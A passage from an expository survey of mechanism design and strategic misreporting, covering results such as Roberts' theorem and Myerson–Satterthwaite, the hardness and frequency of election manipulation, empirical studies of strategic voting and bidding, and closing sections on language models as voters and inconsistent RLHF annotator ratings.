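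These conditions test a given rule without saying what the successful rules look like. Kevin Roberts answered that question in 1979 for agents who may assign any real numbers to the alternatives. His theorem, which *Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality* (2010) restates, concerns deterministic rules under which at least three alternatives can win. If payments can make honesty dominant, the rule must choose the alternative that maximizes a weighted total,

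c(a) + w₁v₁(a) + … + wₙvₙ(a),

where the weights *w* are non-negative and not all zero, and c(*a*) is a fixed bonus for each alternative. Putting all the weight on one agent, without bonuses, gives a dictatorship. Money therefore lets the group share out the weight, but not give up weighted totals.

If supporters of Y count double in the earlier example, Y wins by 18 to 10. The second agent causes a weighted loss of 4 and pays half of it, 2, because she has double weight. The third pays nothing, since Y would win by 12 to 10 without her. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adapts such payments to groups whose preferences jointly train a language model.

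*Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities* (2018) extends Roberts' theorem to some preferences that aren't quasilinear, using willingness to pay in place of value. The extended theorem also requires that nobody loses by taking part and that the mechanism pays no subsidies.

More rules are possible when the designer knows more about what agents want. If everyone knows which agents support X and which support Y, a single number describes each agent. Honesty can then be safe under any rule where reporting a higher value never turns a winner into a loser, provided that winners pay the lowest report with which they would still have won. For example, the group could choose the option with the larger sum of squared reports. X would win by 100 to 45 (36 + 9), and the first agent would pay √45, or about 6.7.

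### Honesty on average

The budget problem can be solved if honesty has to be best only on average, a condition called Bayesian incentive compatibility. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet found the solution, the expected-externality mechanism, in the 1970s. It assumes that agents' values are independent and that everyone knows how they are distributed.

A Groves payment to an agent includes S(*a*), the value that the others report for the chosen alternative. The expected-externality mechanism instead gives her the average of S(*a*) over the values the others might have, given her report. If she expects the others to be honest, she still wants to maximize v(*a*) + S(*a*) on average, so honesty is her best choice. But the amount she receives now depends only on her own report and the known distributions, so the others can finance it in equal shares without affecting their own incentives.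 Since every payment to one agent comes from the others, the budget always balances.

For a buyer and a seller whose values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the mechanism works as follows. If the buyer reports *v*, she takes the object from every seller with a lower value, which costs the seller v²/2 on average. If the seller reports *w*, she gives it up to every buyer with a higher value, which benefits the buyer by (1 − w²)/2 on average. The buyer pays the seller both amounts. After a fixed refund of 1/4, which treats the two sides alike, the buyer pays

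1/4 + (v² − w²)/2,

and gets the object whenever *v* exceeds *w*.

The buyer owes this amount even if no trade takes place. With a value of *v*, she expects to gain v²/2 − 1/12, which is negative if *v* is below about 0.41. At 0.2, for example, she expects to lose about 0.06, so she would rather not take part. A seller with a value above about 0.59 also expects to lose. If they signed the contract before learning their values, each would expect to gain 1/12.

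### A buyer and a seller

*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proved that no other mechanism avoids this difficulty. The proof assumes that the buyer and seller are risk-neutral, that their values are independent, and that each value has a positive probability density throughout an interval. If the intervals overlap, no Bayesian incentive compatible mechanism can make trade happen exactly when the buyer values the object more, unless an outsider pays a subsidy or a buyer or seller who knows her own value expects to lose by taking part.

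The proof is short when both values are uniform between 0 and 1. If trade is efficient, a buyer with value *v* gets the object with probability *v*. A buyer with the slightly higher value *v* + *d* could also report *v*, and the object would be worth *d* more to her whenever she got it. Her expected gain must therefore exceed the first buyer's by at least *d* × *v*. Adding up these steps from 0 shows that a buyer with value *v* must have an expected gain of at least *v*²/2, which averages 1/6 over all buyers. The seller's expected gain must also average at least 1/6. Together they need at least 1/3, but trade creates only 1/6 on average, so an outsider must supply at least 1/6.

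VCG needs the same subsidy. The buyer pays *w* and the seller receives *v*, so the mechanism adds *v* − *w* to each trade, which averages 1/6. Requiring honesty to be the best strategy only on average does not reduce the subsidy here. The general reason, from Holmström, is that if values are independent, payments under this weaker requirement must still match Groves payments in expectation.

Without a subsidy, the buyer and seller must give up some worthwhile trades. Suppose they trade only if *v* exceeds *w* by at least *g*. By the same reasoning, they together need (1 − g)³/3 on average, while trade creates (1 − g)²(1 + 2g)/6. Trade creates enough to cover what they need only if *g* is at least 1/4. At *g* = 1/4, both amounts are 9/64, about 84 per cent of the 1/6 that making every worthwhile trade would create. Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no other rule does better without a subsidy.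 The auction described earlier, in which the two name prices and trade at the midpoint, does equally well in its best equilibrium.

A broker who controls the market would restrict trade further, because her profit is highest if the two trade only when the gap is at least 1/2.

| Arrangement | Average gain from trade | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Every worthwhile trade, with a subsidy | 1/6 | 100% |
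| Best mechanism without a subsidy | 9/64 | 84% |
| Fixed price of 1/2 | 1/8 | 75% |
| Broker's most profitable mechanism, including her profit | 1/12 | 50% |

The assumption about densities matters. If the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, the two can trade at a price of 2 whenever both agree. This produces every worthwhile trade, and neither has reason to lie. The lost gains also become negligible as the numbers of buyers and sellers grow, as shown in many studies cited by *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, beginning with Wilson's in 1985.

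### Whose beliefs?

The main objection to mechanisms of this kind is that agents may not hold the beliefs the designer assumed. In the expected-externality mechanism, the term v²/2 is correct only if the seller's value is uniform between 0 and 1. Consider a buyer who values the object at 0.3 but believes that the seller's value is uniform between 0 and 0.5. If she reports 0.3, she expects to get the object with probability 0.6, which is worth 0.18 to her, and her report adds 0.045 to her payment. If she reports 0.5, she expects to get it for certain, which is worth 0.3, and her report adds 0.125. Her expected gain is 0.04 higher with the second report, so she overstates her value. If her belief is right, she will sometimes buy the object from a seller who values it more than she does.

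This objection applies to the positive results, such as the expected-externality mechanism and the figure of 9/64, but it does not weaken the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem. A designer who knows the distributions can do anything that a less informed one can, so assuming shared and accurate beliefs makes that impossibility result stronger.

A mechanism's rules don't have to mention beliefs, and the midpoint auction's don't. But the traders must then work out what to expect from each other and settle on the good equilibrium instead of one with less trade or none.

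Another reply is that a platform handling thousands of similar trades can estimate the distribution of values from its records. This works better for traders who appear only once, because those who expect to return face the ratchet effect described earlier.

The designer can also set a fixed price and ask each side only whether it wants to trade, which makes honesty a dominant strategy whatever the sides believe about each other. In the uniform case, a price of 1/2 gives an average gain of 1/8, only 1/64 less than the best mechanism that relies on shared beliefs. Choosing the price still takes some knowledge of the likely values, since a price of 0.9 would give only 0.045. Modest knowledge can be enough, however. McAfee (2007) shows in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* that if the seller's median value is below the buyer's, a suitable fixed price always secures at least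 half of the possible gains.

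## How often does manipulation pay, and can it be made too hard to find?

Most elections can't charge voters for their influence, and voters' preferences seldom fit on a single line. Such elections have to use a rule that voters can sometimes manipulate. This would matter little if the opportunities were rare, or if voters couldn't work out which false ballot to cast.

### Finding a useful lie

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989), in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, proposed that the difficulty of computing a manipulation might keep voters honest. They assume that the manipulator knows every other ballot and must decide whether any ballot she could cast would make a given candidate *c* win. If she can answer this for each candidate she prefers to the one who would win if she voted honestly, she knows whether she can manipulate the election.

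With ten candidates, she could submit any of 3,628,800 rankings, but for many voting rules she doesn't need to check them all. She puts *c* first and fills the remaining places from the top down, each time choosing any candidate who can take that place without beating *c*. If nobody fits at any place, she can't make *c* win.

In the five-voter Borda example, the other four ballots give A 9 points, B 7, C 5 and D 3. A B-supporter ranks B first, which raises B's total to 10. Ranking A second would give A 11 points, so she ranks C second. Ranking A third would tie A with B at 10, so she ranks D third and A last. The method therefore produces the ballot B C D A, which is the same lie that elected B in the example.

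The method works if the rule elects the candidate with the highest score, and ranking a candidate above more of the others never lowers its score. Suppose the method gets stuck although some other ballot would elect *c*. Let *u* be the unplaced candidate that this winning ballot ranks highest. If *u* took the next free place, it would rank above no more candidates than it does on the winning ballot, so its score would be no higher. The score of *c* would be no lower, because *c* is in first place. So *u* could take that place without beating *c*, which contradicts the assumption that the method was stuck.

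Bartholdi and colleagues list plurality, Borda, maximin and Copeland's method among the rules that are easy to manipulate in this way. Maximin elects the candidate whose worst pairwise result is best, and Copeland's method scores each candidate by pairwise wins minus losses.

They also found a rule that resists the method. Second-order Copeland breaks ties by adding up the Copeland scores of the opponents each candidate has beaten, and chess federations use it or close variants. Moving one candidate up a ballot can help every rival who has beaten that candidate, so the voter can't judge each place separately. Deciding whether she can make *c* win is NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems whose "yes" answers are quick to check. No known method solves every case of such a problem in a number of steps that grows only as a power of the problem's size.

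*Single transferable vote resists strategic voting* (Bartholdi and Orlin, 1991) gave the same kind of result for a rule used in many public elections. The single transferable vote (called instant runoff when there is one winner) repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-place votes and transfers those ballots to their next choices. Changing one ballot can change who is eliminated first, and therefore every later round.

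### Hard cases and typical cases

NP-completeness concerns the worst case. Even if manipulation is NP-complete, a method could find a useful lie quickly in nearly every election and be slow only on a few contrived ones. Walsh (2010), in *Where are the hard manipulation problems?*, warns that NP-completeness results may not reflect how hard manipulation is in practice. In experiments with the single transferable vote, a computer could nearly always find a lone voter's manipulation, or show that there was none, with little computation.

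These hardness results also require the number of candidates to grow. With four candidates, a voter has only 24 possible ballots and can try them all. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Complexity of Manipulating Elections with Few Candidates*, find that a few candidates are enough to make manipulation hard for a coalition whose members have unequal voting weights, as shareholders do. Manipulation remains easy for a lone voter or a coalition whose votes count equally.

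### Counting the opportunities

Three theorems put a lower bound on how often lying helps a voter. All three assume that each voter is equally likely to hold any ranking, independently of the other voters. The distance between two rules is the share of profiles at which they elect different winners, and ε is a rule's distance from the rules the theorem must exclude.

The earlier rule for 100 voters, which elects the first voter's favourite unless the other 99 all rank it last, is rarely open to manipulation because it differs from a dictatorship at fewer than one profile in 10^47. Common rules are much further from a dictatorship. Plurality is also far from any rule that lets only two alternatives win. With three alternatives and many voters, each alternative wins about a third of the time, so about a third of the results would have to change to rule one out.

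In *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives*, Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011) consider a random voter who replaces her ranking with another drawn at random. Their proof is an approximate version of Gibbard's, which uses Arrow's theorem. If such misreports rarely benefit the voter, the choice between *a* and *b* seldom depends on where voters rank *c*. The voting rule then yields a ranking rule that satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives and rarely produces a cycle. Approximate versions of Arrow's theorem show that such a ranking rule is close to a dictatorship or to a rule that always puts the same alternative at the top or the bottom. The voting rule must therefore be close to a dictatorship or to a rule with only two possible winners.

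With three alternatives, a voter has only five false ballots to try, so this theorem has no bearing on computational hardness. Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009), in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, extended the result to four or more alternatives, but only for neutral rules, which treat all alternatives alike. Mossel and Rácz (2011), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, removed that restriction, which had excluded many ordinary rules because a tie-break that treats voters alike often has to favour an alternative. A rule also isn't neutral if someone on the ballot can't win, and Mossel and Rácz give the example of a dead man who received 828 votes in a 2010 New York State Senate election.

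In the table, *n* is the number of voters, *m* is the number of alternatives, and *C* and *C′* are fixed positive constants.

| Theorem | Rules covered | ε is the distance from | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friedgut and colleagues | Three alternatives | Dictatorships and rules with only two possible winners | A random lie by a random voter pays with probability Cε⁶/n, or C′ε²/n if the rule is neutral |
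| Isaksson and colleagues | Neutral, four or more alternatives | Rules that depend on one voter | A voter can gain at a share ε²/(10⁴n³m³⁰) of profiles |
| Mossel and Rácz | Three or more alternatives | All strategyproof rules | A voter can gain at a share ε¹⁵/(10³⁹n⁶⁷m¹⁶⁶) of profiles |

The last theorem, by Mossel and Rácz, also measures distance more sensibly. A rule that always elects one voter's last choice is easy to manipulate, even though it depends on a single voter, and only their measure places it far from the rules that can't be manipulated.

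These limits are useless as estimates of frequency. With ten voters, four alternatives and ε = 0.1, the second is about one in 10^27 and the third about one in 10^221. Mossel and Rácz say their bounds are not tight and that they didn't try to optimize them. The limits matter because they shrink only as powers of *n* and *m*. Doubling the number of voters divides the second limit by eight, whereas a probability that halved with every extra voter would soon be negligible.

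A voter can also search for a useful lie at random. Isaksson and colleagues show that if a random voter shuffles four neighbouring alternatives on her ballot, the probability that she gains again shrinks only as a power of *n* and *m*. So no rule can make useful lies both extremely rare and extremely hard to find on average, unless it is close to one of those excluded. This conclusion depends on the theorems' assumptions about how ballots are distributed.

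### What uniformly random rankings hide

Any estimate of how often manipulation pays has to assume something about the ballots. Friedgut and colleagues point out that for any rule, one could imagine a population whose rankings never let anyone manipulate. But drawing rankings uniformly at random makes all alternatives equally popular on average, so close results are common. If a million voters each toss a fair coin between two candidates, the chance of an exact tie is about one in 1,250. If each supports the first candidate with probability 0.51, the chance is less than one in 10^80. Real voters' rankings also aren't independent, because voters read the same news and follow the same parties.

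The theorems also average over voters. Friedgut and colleagues note that perhaps only a few voters can find a useful lie. A proof that manipulation is hard for most voters in realistic elections would therefore be consistent with all three theorems, but a rule can be NP-complete to manipulate without being hard for most voters to manipulate in such elections.

### Large electorates and coalitions

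In the coin-toss election, the chance of a tie is about 8 per cent with 100 voters, 0.8 per cent with 10,000 and 0.08 per cent with a million. The typical gap between the candidates grows like √*n*, so the chance of a tie falls like 1/√*n*. Friedgut and colleagues state that the share of profiles at which any single voter can manipulate plurality falls at least this fast. *The Impact of a Coalition* (2022) cites Baharad and Neeman, who prove the same rate for several rules, even when voters' preferences have small local correlations.

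An honest ballot is just as unlikely to matter as a strategic one, so the low odds don't make honesty the better choice. Suppose two candidates have about 45 per cent support each and a voter's favourite has 10 per cent. A vote for her favourite has practically no chance of deciding the election, while a vote for whichever leader she prefers has a small chance. Voting for that leader is therefore the better choice, although she expects to gain very little from it.

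Voters can gain more by acting together. Suppose a coalition votes after a million others have tossed their coins. The gap it has to overcome is typically around 1,000 votes:

| Size of coalition | Chance that it can decide the result |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 68% |
| 3,000 | 99.7% |

*Where are the really hard manipulation problems?* (2009) reports general results on how large a coalition must be to change the result of an election. Procaccia and Rosenschein proved, for most scoring rules and many distributions of votes, that a coalition's chance of changing the result tends to zero if its size grows more slowly than the square root of the number of voters, and to one if it grows faster. Xia and Conitzer found a similar split for a wide range of rules, including the single transferable vote, Copeland and maximin, when voters draw their rankings independently from the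 same distribution and every ranking is possible. As the electorate grows, either the coalition is almost certainly too small to change the result, or it can, with high probability, easily make any alternative win.

In *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power*, Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz (2012) showed that the chance of successful manipulation by a coalition of size *c*√*n* rises smoothly from zero to one as *c* grows. They take this as a sign that finding a manipulation may seldom be hard for a coalition in practice.

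A coalition of a few thousand is enough to change the result only if the candidates are evenly matched. If each of the million voters supports the leader with probability 0.51, her lead is about 20,000, and a coalition of 3,000 has practically no chance of overturning it.

### Strategy-proofness in the large

Large numbers help more in auctions and matching, where each agent gets its own outcome. Eduardo Azevedo and Eric Budish call a mechanism strategy-proof in the large if an agent's average gain from any lie shrinks to nothing as the number of agents grows. *Scalable Fair Division for 'At Most One' Preferences* (2019) sets out the condition. The other agents need not be honest, but their reports must be independent draws from a distribution in which every report is possible. For any such distribution and any ε above zero, once there are enough agents,

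E[u(f(t, R))] ≥ E[u(f(r, R))] − ε.

The condition requires honesty to be nearly best only on average, not against every *R*. But unlike Bayesian incentive compatibility, it must hold for all such distributions, so the designer doesn't need to know what agents believe about each other.

Uniform-price auctions pass this test, as *Efficiency, Envy, and Incentives in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025) notes. Suppose 1,000 bidders each want one of 500 identical items, and each bidder's value is equally likely to be any whole number of pence from 1 to 100. The highest 500 bids win, and every winner pays the lowest winning bid, which will be close to 50p. A bidder can lower the price only if her own bid sets it, and then only as far as the next bid below. With about ten bidders bidding each whole number of pence, she can rarely gain anything by doing so.

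If each winner instead pays her own bid, the auction fails the test. If the others bid honestly, a bidder who values the item at 90p can bid 55p, almost certainly win, and gain 35p. Adding bidders and items in proportion makes the winning threshold easier to predict, so her gain from lying doesn't shrink.

Plurality voting passes too, but for a less useful reason. In a large electorate, a single ballot hardly ever changes the result, so a voter does nearly as well with any ballot as with any other, including a tactical vote for one of the two leaders.

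*Efficiency, Envy, and Incentives in Combinatorial Assignment* objects that large-market conditions of this kind limit each agent's gain separately and assume that agents will settle for a nearly optimal report. If thousands of agents each lie for a tiny gain, the outcome may still change a lot. The paper therefore requires a stronger condition, that in a large market honesty is, with high probability, a dominant strategy for all agents at once.

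### What must a manipulator know?

Few voters know all the other ballots, although Bartholdi and colleagues assumed that a manipulator does. In *Dominating Manipulations in Voting with Partial Information*, Conitzer, Walsh and Xia (2011) consider a voter who knows only that the others' ballots form one of a set of possible profiles. A false ballot dominates her honest one if it gives her a better result for at least one profile in the set and a worse result for none. If no false ballot does this, a cautious voter has little reason to lie.

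| What the voter knows about the other ballots | Is she ever sure that a lie can't hurt? |
|---|---|
| Everything | Yes, under any non-dictatorial rule if at least three alternatives can win |
| The current scores | Yes, under most scoring rules |
| Only the current winner | No, under most rules |
| Nothing | No, under Borda or any rule that always elects a Condorcet winner when there is one |

If a voter knows nothing about how the others will vote, every other scoring rule is also safe in this sense when there are at least 6(*m* − 2) other voters, where *m* is the number of alternatives. For four alternatives, the minimum is 12 other voters.

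The Borda example shows how not knowing the other ballots discourages lying. The B-supporter's false ballot, B C D A, works because A and B are the leaders. Suppose instead that two of the other four voters had reported A C D B and the other two had reported C A D B. Her honest ballot, B A C D, would then elect A over C by 12 points to 11, while the lie would elect C, which she likes less than A, by 12 to 10.

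But this protection is weak, because it requires only that a lie could backfire in some case, however unlikely. A voter may reasonably take that risk if she thinks A and B are probably the leaders, which she can learn from any opinion poll.

Small gaps in her knowledge can also make the calculation harder. Conitzer and colleagues prove that finding a dominating lie under Borda is NP-hard even when she is missing at most four pairwise comparisons from each ballot. This is again a worst-case result, and the difficulty depends on what the lie must achieve. *Complexity of Manipulation with Partial Information in Voting* (2016) studies strong manipulation, where a ballot must make a chosen candidate win however the gaps are filled, and finds that problem easy in most cases.

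Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, tested experimentally how hard it is to manipulate elections. They trained more than 100,000 small neural networks to vote strategically in elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. Each network received one voter's utilities and partial information, such as how many voters ranked each candidate first, and chose a ranking to submit. The researchers compared the voter's average utility with what she would have got by voting honestly.

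In two of the three models of voters' preferences, sufficiently large neural networks could gain by misreporting under all eight rules tested, even when they knew only which candidate won each pairwise contest. First-place counts were much less useful. With six candidates, they helped the networks manipulate plurality but hardly any other rule. Borda was easy to manipulate. Instant runoff was fairly resistant, although a manipulator with full information could often gain by misreporting.

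The networks gained least overall against maximin, which Holliday and colleagues call Minimax, and Split Cycle, which resolves majority cycles by discarding the narrowest victory in each. In the third model, which places voters and candidates at random on a plane, even the best networks couldn't gain from manipulation under either rule. All the other voters in these experiments voted honestly, so the results don't show what happens when everybody votes strategically.

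Worst-case complexity did not predict these results well. Maximin is easy to manipulate for a voter who knows every ballot, because filling places from the top works. Nanson's rule, which repeatedly eliminates candidates with below-average Borda scores, is NP-hard to manipulate as the number of candidates grows, yet the networks learned to gain by manipulating it in the same two models.

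## Do people misreport when it pays, and tell the truth when it does not?

Some people do, but many don't. In German elections, only about a third of voters whose favourite candidate cannot win vote for somebody else. In an Israeli matching system that gives applicants no reason to lie, about a fifth of those studied still submitted rankings that almost certainly weren't true.

### Voters who desert their favourite

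Election results alone can't show how many voters are strategic, because nobody observes what the voters truly prefer. *On the Extent of Strategic Voting* (Spenkuch, 2013) cites Degan and Merlo's proof that the votes in any single election are consistent with sincere voting under some set of preferences. Researchers who asked voters about their preferences usually found that between 3 and 17 per cent had voted for someone other than their favourite. But these estimates are unreliable, because the design of the survey questions can change them by a factor of seven.

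Spenkuch tested for strategic voting using German elections, in which each voter casts two votes at the same time. The list vote goes to a party and largely determines its share of seats in parliament, so a voter usually has no reason to give it to any party but the one she wants. The candidate vote elects a local member by plurality in one of 299 districts, where a vote for a candidate with no chance of winning achieves nothing. If everybody voted sincerely, 100 extra list votes for a small party in a precinct would come with about 100 extra votes for its local candidate, compared with none if everybody voted strategically and the candidate had no chance.

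In the 2005 and 2009 elections, such candidates got about 65. Spenkuch concludes that roughly 35 per cent of voters abandon a favourite who can't win. His estimates stayed between 28 and 41 per cent when he tried more than 25 other ways of deciding which candidates voters had considered hopeless.

Voters might also desert a small party's candidate because she is less impressive than her rivals. Spenkuch allows for this by comparing precincts that vote on the same candidates. Two further findings suggest that the deserters were acting strategically. Voters were about three times as likely to desert their favourite when an allied party's candidate still had a chance. And if voters simply enjoyed backing the winner, they would also have deserted runners-up who trailed badly, but they didn't.

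Experience seems to matter too. In the first election after reunification, in December 1990, East Germans were almost 16 percentage points less likely than West Germans to vote strategically. By 2005 the gap had disappeared.

Germany's 2005 federal election provided an unusual test. A candidate in Dresden died eleven days before the election, so her district voted two weeks after the rest of the country. By then the other results were known, and the press had reported that a flaw in the seat formula could make the Christian Democrats lose a seat in parliament if they won too many votes. The threshold was about 41,000 list votes in the district. They had won 49,638 there in 2002, but this time they won 38,208, even though they came first in the candidate vote. Spenkuch (2012), in *Please Don't Vote for Me*, finds that some of their supporters abstained or gave the list vote to an allied party,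 while some of their opponents voted for them to hurt them. He estimates that at least 12 per cent of eligible voters reacted strategically, though his 2013 paper puts this lower limit at 9 per cent.

### Willing to desert, or seen to desert

A study of Japan arrives at figures that look incompatible with the German ones. Kawai and Watanabe (2013), in *Inferring Strategic Voting*, estimate that between 63.4 and 84.9 per cent of voters are strategic, but that only 1.4 to 4.2 per cent voted for someone other than their favourite. (The abstract seems to give the second figure as a share of strategic voters. An earlier draft gives the corresponding figure as a share of all voters. It is small either way.)

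*Inferring Strategic Voting* (Kawai and Watanabe, 2010 draft) uses data from 175 districts in the 2005 general election to estimate how many voters are strategic. For example, two similar liberal towns might be in different districts, one liberal and one conservative, each with a liberal, a centrist and a conservative candidate. Sincere voters would vote much the same way in both towns, but strategic voters in the conservative district would move to the centrist if they thought the liberal had no chance. Systematic differences like this give only a range for the number of strategic voters, because the researchers can't observe voters' beliefs about each candidate's chances.

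A strategic voter in this sense considers when her vote could change the result. If her favourite is one of the two leaders, she votes for her favourite, as a sincere voter would. Suppose 700 of 1,000 voters are strategic and 60 of the 1,000 prefer a candidate who can't win. If strategic voters are as common among those 60 as elsewhere, 42 of the 60 desert their favourite. One could then correctly report that 70 per cent of the electorate is strategic, that 70 per cent of voters with a hopeless favourite desert, or that 4.2 per cent of all voters desert.

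| Study | What it counts | Out of | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kawai and Watanabe, Japan | Voters who consider when their vote could matter | All voters | 63–85% |
| Spenkuch, Germany | Voters who desert their favourite | Those whose favourite can't win | About 35% |
| Spenkuch, Dresden | Voters who reacted to the reversed incentives | Eligible voters in one district | At least 9% or 12% |
| Earlier surveys | Voters who say they voted against their favourite | Survey respondents | 3–17% |

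The different denominators explain why the survey figures are so low, but not the whole gap between Japan and Germany. Some of that gap may come from how the studies treat a voter who stays with a weak candidate. The Japanese model can still treat her as strategic if she thinks the candidate has some chance, whereas the German model counts her as sincere.

Dividing voters into two types may be too simple. In *Expressive vs. strategic voters* (Spenkuch, 2018), neither the theory that people vote to change the result nor the theory that they vote to express support could explain the main patterns in the German data. The same person may abandon her favourite in an election she considers important but not in another.

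A small share of voters deserting their first choice can still change many results. The Japanese draft estimates that if everyone had voted sincerely, one party would have won 17 to 40 more of the 175 seats, because winning margins were often small. In Germany, about one district in ten would have had a different winner, but these changes would have largely cancelled out across the country.

### Overbidding when honesty is best

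Sincere voters in these elections pass up a possible gain. In laboratory auctions, some people misreport even under a strategyproof mechanism, where they cannot gain by misreporting.

In a second-price auction, where the winner pays the highest losing bid, bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy. Kagel and Levin (1993), in *Independent Private Value Auctions*, told each participant what the item was worth to them, so the experimenters knew what an honest bid would be. Only about three bids in ten were close to the bidder's value, and most of the others were above it.

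Bidders can easily fail to notice that overbidding is a mistake. Suppose a bidder values an item at 10 and bids 12 against four honest rivals, whose values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 20. Her extra 2 matters only if the highest rival bid is between 10 and 12, which happens in about one auction in fifteen. She then wins but pays, on average, about 1 more than the item is worth to her. In every other auction she gets the same result as with an honest bid, and when she wins for less than 10 she may even credit her high bid.

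### Misranking in the Israeli psychology match

In deferred acceptance, applicants propose to programmes in the order they listed them, and each programme provisionally keeps the best proposals it has received so far. This procedure is strategyproof for the side that proposes. No place is final until the proposals stop, so an applicant rejected by her first choice can compete for her second on the same terms as if she had listed it first.

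The programmes have no such guarantee. Suppose programmes X and Y have one place each. Ann prefers X and Ben prefers Y, but X prefers Ben and Y prefers Ann. If everyone reports honestly, both applicants get their first choice and both programmes get their second. If X falsely reports that it would never admit Ann, she applies to Y, which drops Ben for her. Ben then applies to X, so X gets its first choice.

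Israel introduced deferred acceptance for graduate programmes in psychology. Some programmes offered places both with and without a scholarship, and applicants could rank the two separately. The scholarship came with no conditions, so hardly anyone could have a reason to prefer the unfunded place at the same programme. Yet in *The Limits of Incentives in Economic Matching Procedures*, Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer (2021) found that about a fifth of the applicants who ranked such programmes put the unfunded place higher or left the funded one off their lists.

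Some of these applicants may have feared that asking for money would hurt their chances of admission. Deferred acceptance rules this out, because a programme that refuses an applicant a scholarship still considers her for an unfunded place. Weaker applicants misreported more often, but they were unlikely to win a scholarship anyway, so most of the false rankings probably did not harm the applicants.

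This last point limits what we can conclude about irrationality from the Israeli evidence. Strategyproofness requires only that honesty be at least as good as any other report, so an applicant who correctly believes she has no chance of a scholarship loses nothing by leaving it off her list. She may even have a reason to leave it off. *Expectations-Based Loss Aversion May Help Explain Seemingly Dominated Choices in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Dreyfuss, Heffetz and Rabin, 2022) suggests that people may avoid listing a prize because they dread hoping for it and then missing it. The proof of strategyproofness doesn't cover such preferences, because it assumes that people care only about the place they receive. But some applicants misjudged their chances and lost a scholarship by not listing it.

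### Making honesty obvious

Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, traces some of these errors to the reasoning a mechanism requires. To see that honesty is best in a second-price auction, a bidder has to compare her possible bids separately for each set of bids the others might make. Many people don't reason this way. A bidder who values the item at 10 and compares only the range of possible results sees that she may lose with an honest bid, while a bid of 12 may win the item for almost nothing.

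Li therefore proposed a stricter condition. Take the first moment at which honesty and some other strategy call for different actions. Honesty is obviously dominant if, for every such strategy,

worst possible result of honesty ≥ best possible result of the other strategy,

where each side covers everything that could still happen from that moment on. A mechanism is obviously strategyproof if every agent has an honest strategy of this kind. Li proves that these are exactly the strategies that someone who can't reason case by case can still recognize as dominant.

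An ascending clock auction meets the condition. The price rises until only one bidder remains, and she pays the price at which the last rival left. At a price of 6, our bidder can leave and get nothing, or plan to stay until 10 and get nothing at worst. Once the price passes 10, she can only get nothing or lose money by staying. A second-price auction fails the condition, although it gives the same result when everyone is honest.

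Li compared the two auctions in the laboratory, and bids were much closer to true values in the clock auction. He also tested two ways of handing out four cash prizes to four people in order of priority. In the first, which is obviously strategyproof, participants took turns picking from the remaining prizes. In the second, which is strategyproof but not obviously so, they submitted rankings in advance and a computer picked for them. Although they only had to rank four sums of money from largest to smallest, about 36 per cent of the games with rankings failed to produce the result that honest play would have given, compared with about 7 per cent of the games with turns.

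But obvious strategyproofness is often unavailable. Ashlagi and Gonczarowski (2018) prove in *Stable Matching Mechanisms Are Not Obviously Strategy-Proof* that no obviously strategyproof mechanism can always reproduce the results of deferred acceptance. A clock auction also requires all bidders to take part at the same time, whereas they can submit sealed bids whenever they like. A designer who can't change the procedure can still change how she explains it, for example with the menu descriptions discussed earlier.

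### Language models as voters

Strategic voting is easier to test in language models, because the experimenter can assign their preferences. Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?*, built a benchmark of 600 small elections. Each has five voters and three to five options, and uses plurality, Borda, approval voting, instant runoff or a version of Copeland's method. The model receives its true ranking of the options, the other four ballots and the tie-break rule, and must return a ballot. A program tries every ballot the model could cast, at most 120, and records which ones would get it a better result than a truthful one. Such a ballot exists in exactly half of the elections.

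The paper describes a planned run of 9,600 responses from four models but reports no results, only two baselines for comparison. A voter who is always honest never finds a useful lie, and a random ballot is a useful lie in 22 per cent of the elections where one exists. Random ballots also misreport preferences in 93 per cent of the elections where lying can't help, so a high success rate would show skill only if the model also stayed honest when it had nothing to gain.

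The benchmark gives the model one of four instructions: to vote honestly, to get the best winner it can, to remember the civic value of honesty, or to act as an expert. A model that succeeds under the second would show that it can manipulate when told to, not that it would do so unprompted. The approval results will also depend on the benchmark's definition of an honest ballot, which is one that approves exactly the top half of the options, rounded up. With three options, that means approving two, so a voter who approves only her favourite counts as misreporting, although she has said nothing false about her ranking.

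### Annotators with nothing settled to report

Everything so far assumes that people have a true preference, which they either report or misreport. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that this is often untrue of annotators, the people whose ratings of model outputs are used in training. Some have no opinion but answer anyway, and others form one on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. Survey researchers have documented both behaviors among the general public since the 1960s.

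The evidence comes from two sets of ratings on 100-point scales. One annotator rated the same exchange, "Hello" and a friendly reply, three times and gave it scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another rated the harm of a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 and a reworded version at 0. Annotators' scores for two requests that the researchers judged equivalent differed by more than 30 points in about one case in six.

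Ghafouri and colleagues also examined 44 cases in which an annotator had given the same exchange ratings at least 15 points apart, and attributed 57 per cent of them to a lack of any real preference. Because these cases were selected for inconsistency, the figure doesn't mean that most annotators lack preferences. The classification also depends on the researchers' judgement of the content. They assumed that nobody has grounds for a preference about a greeting, so inconsistent ratings of greetings went into this category almost by definition.

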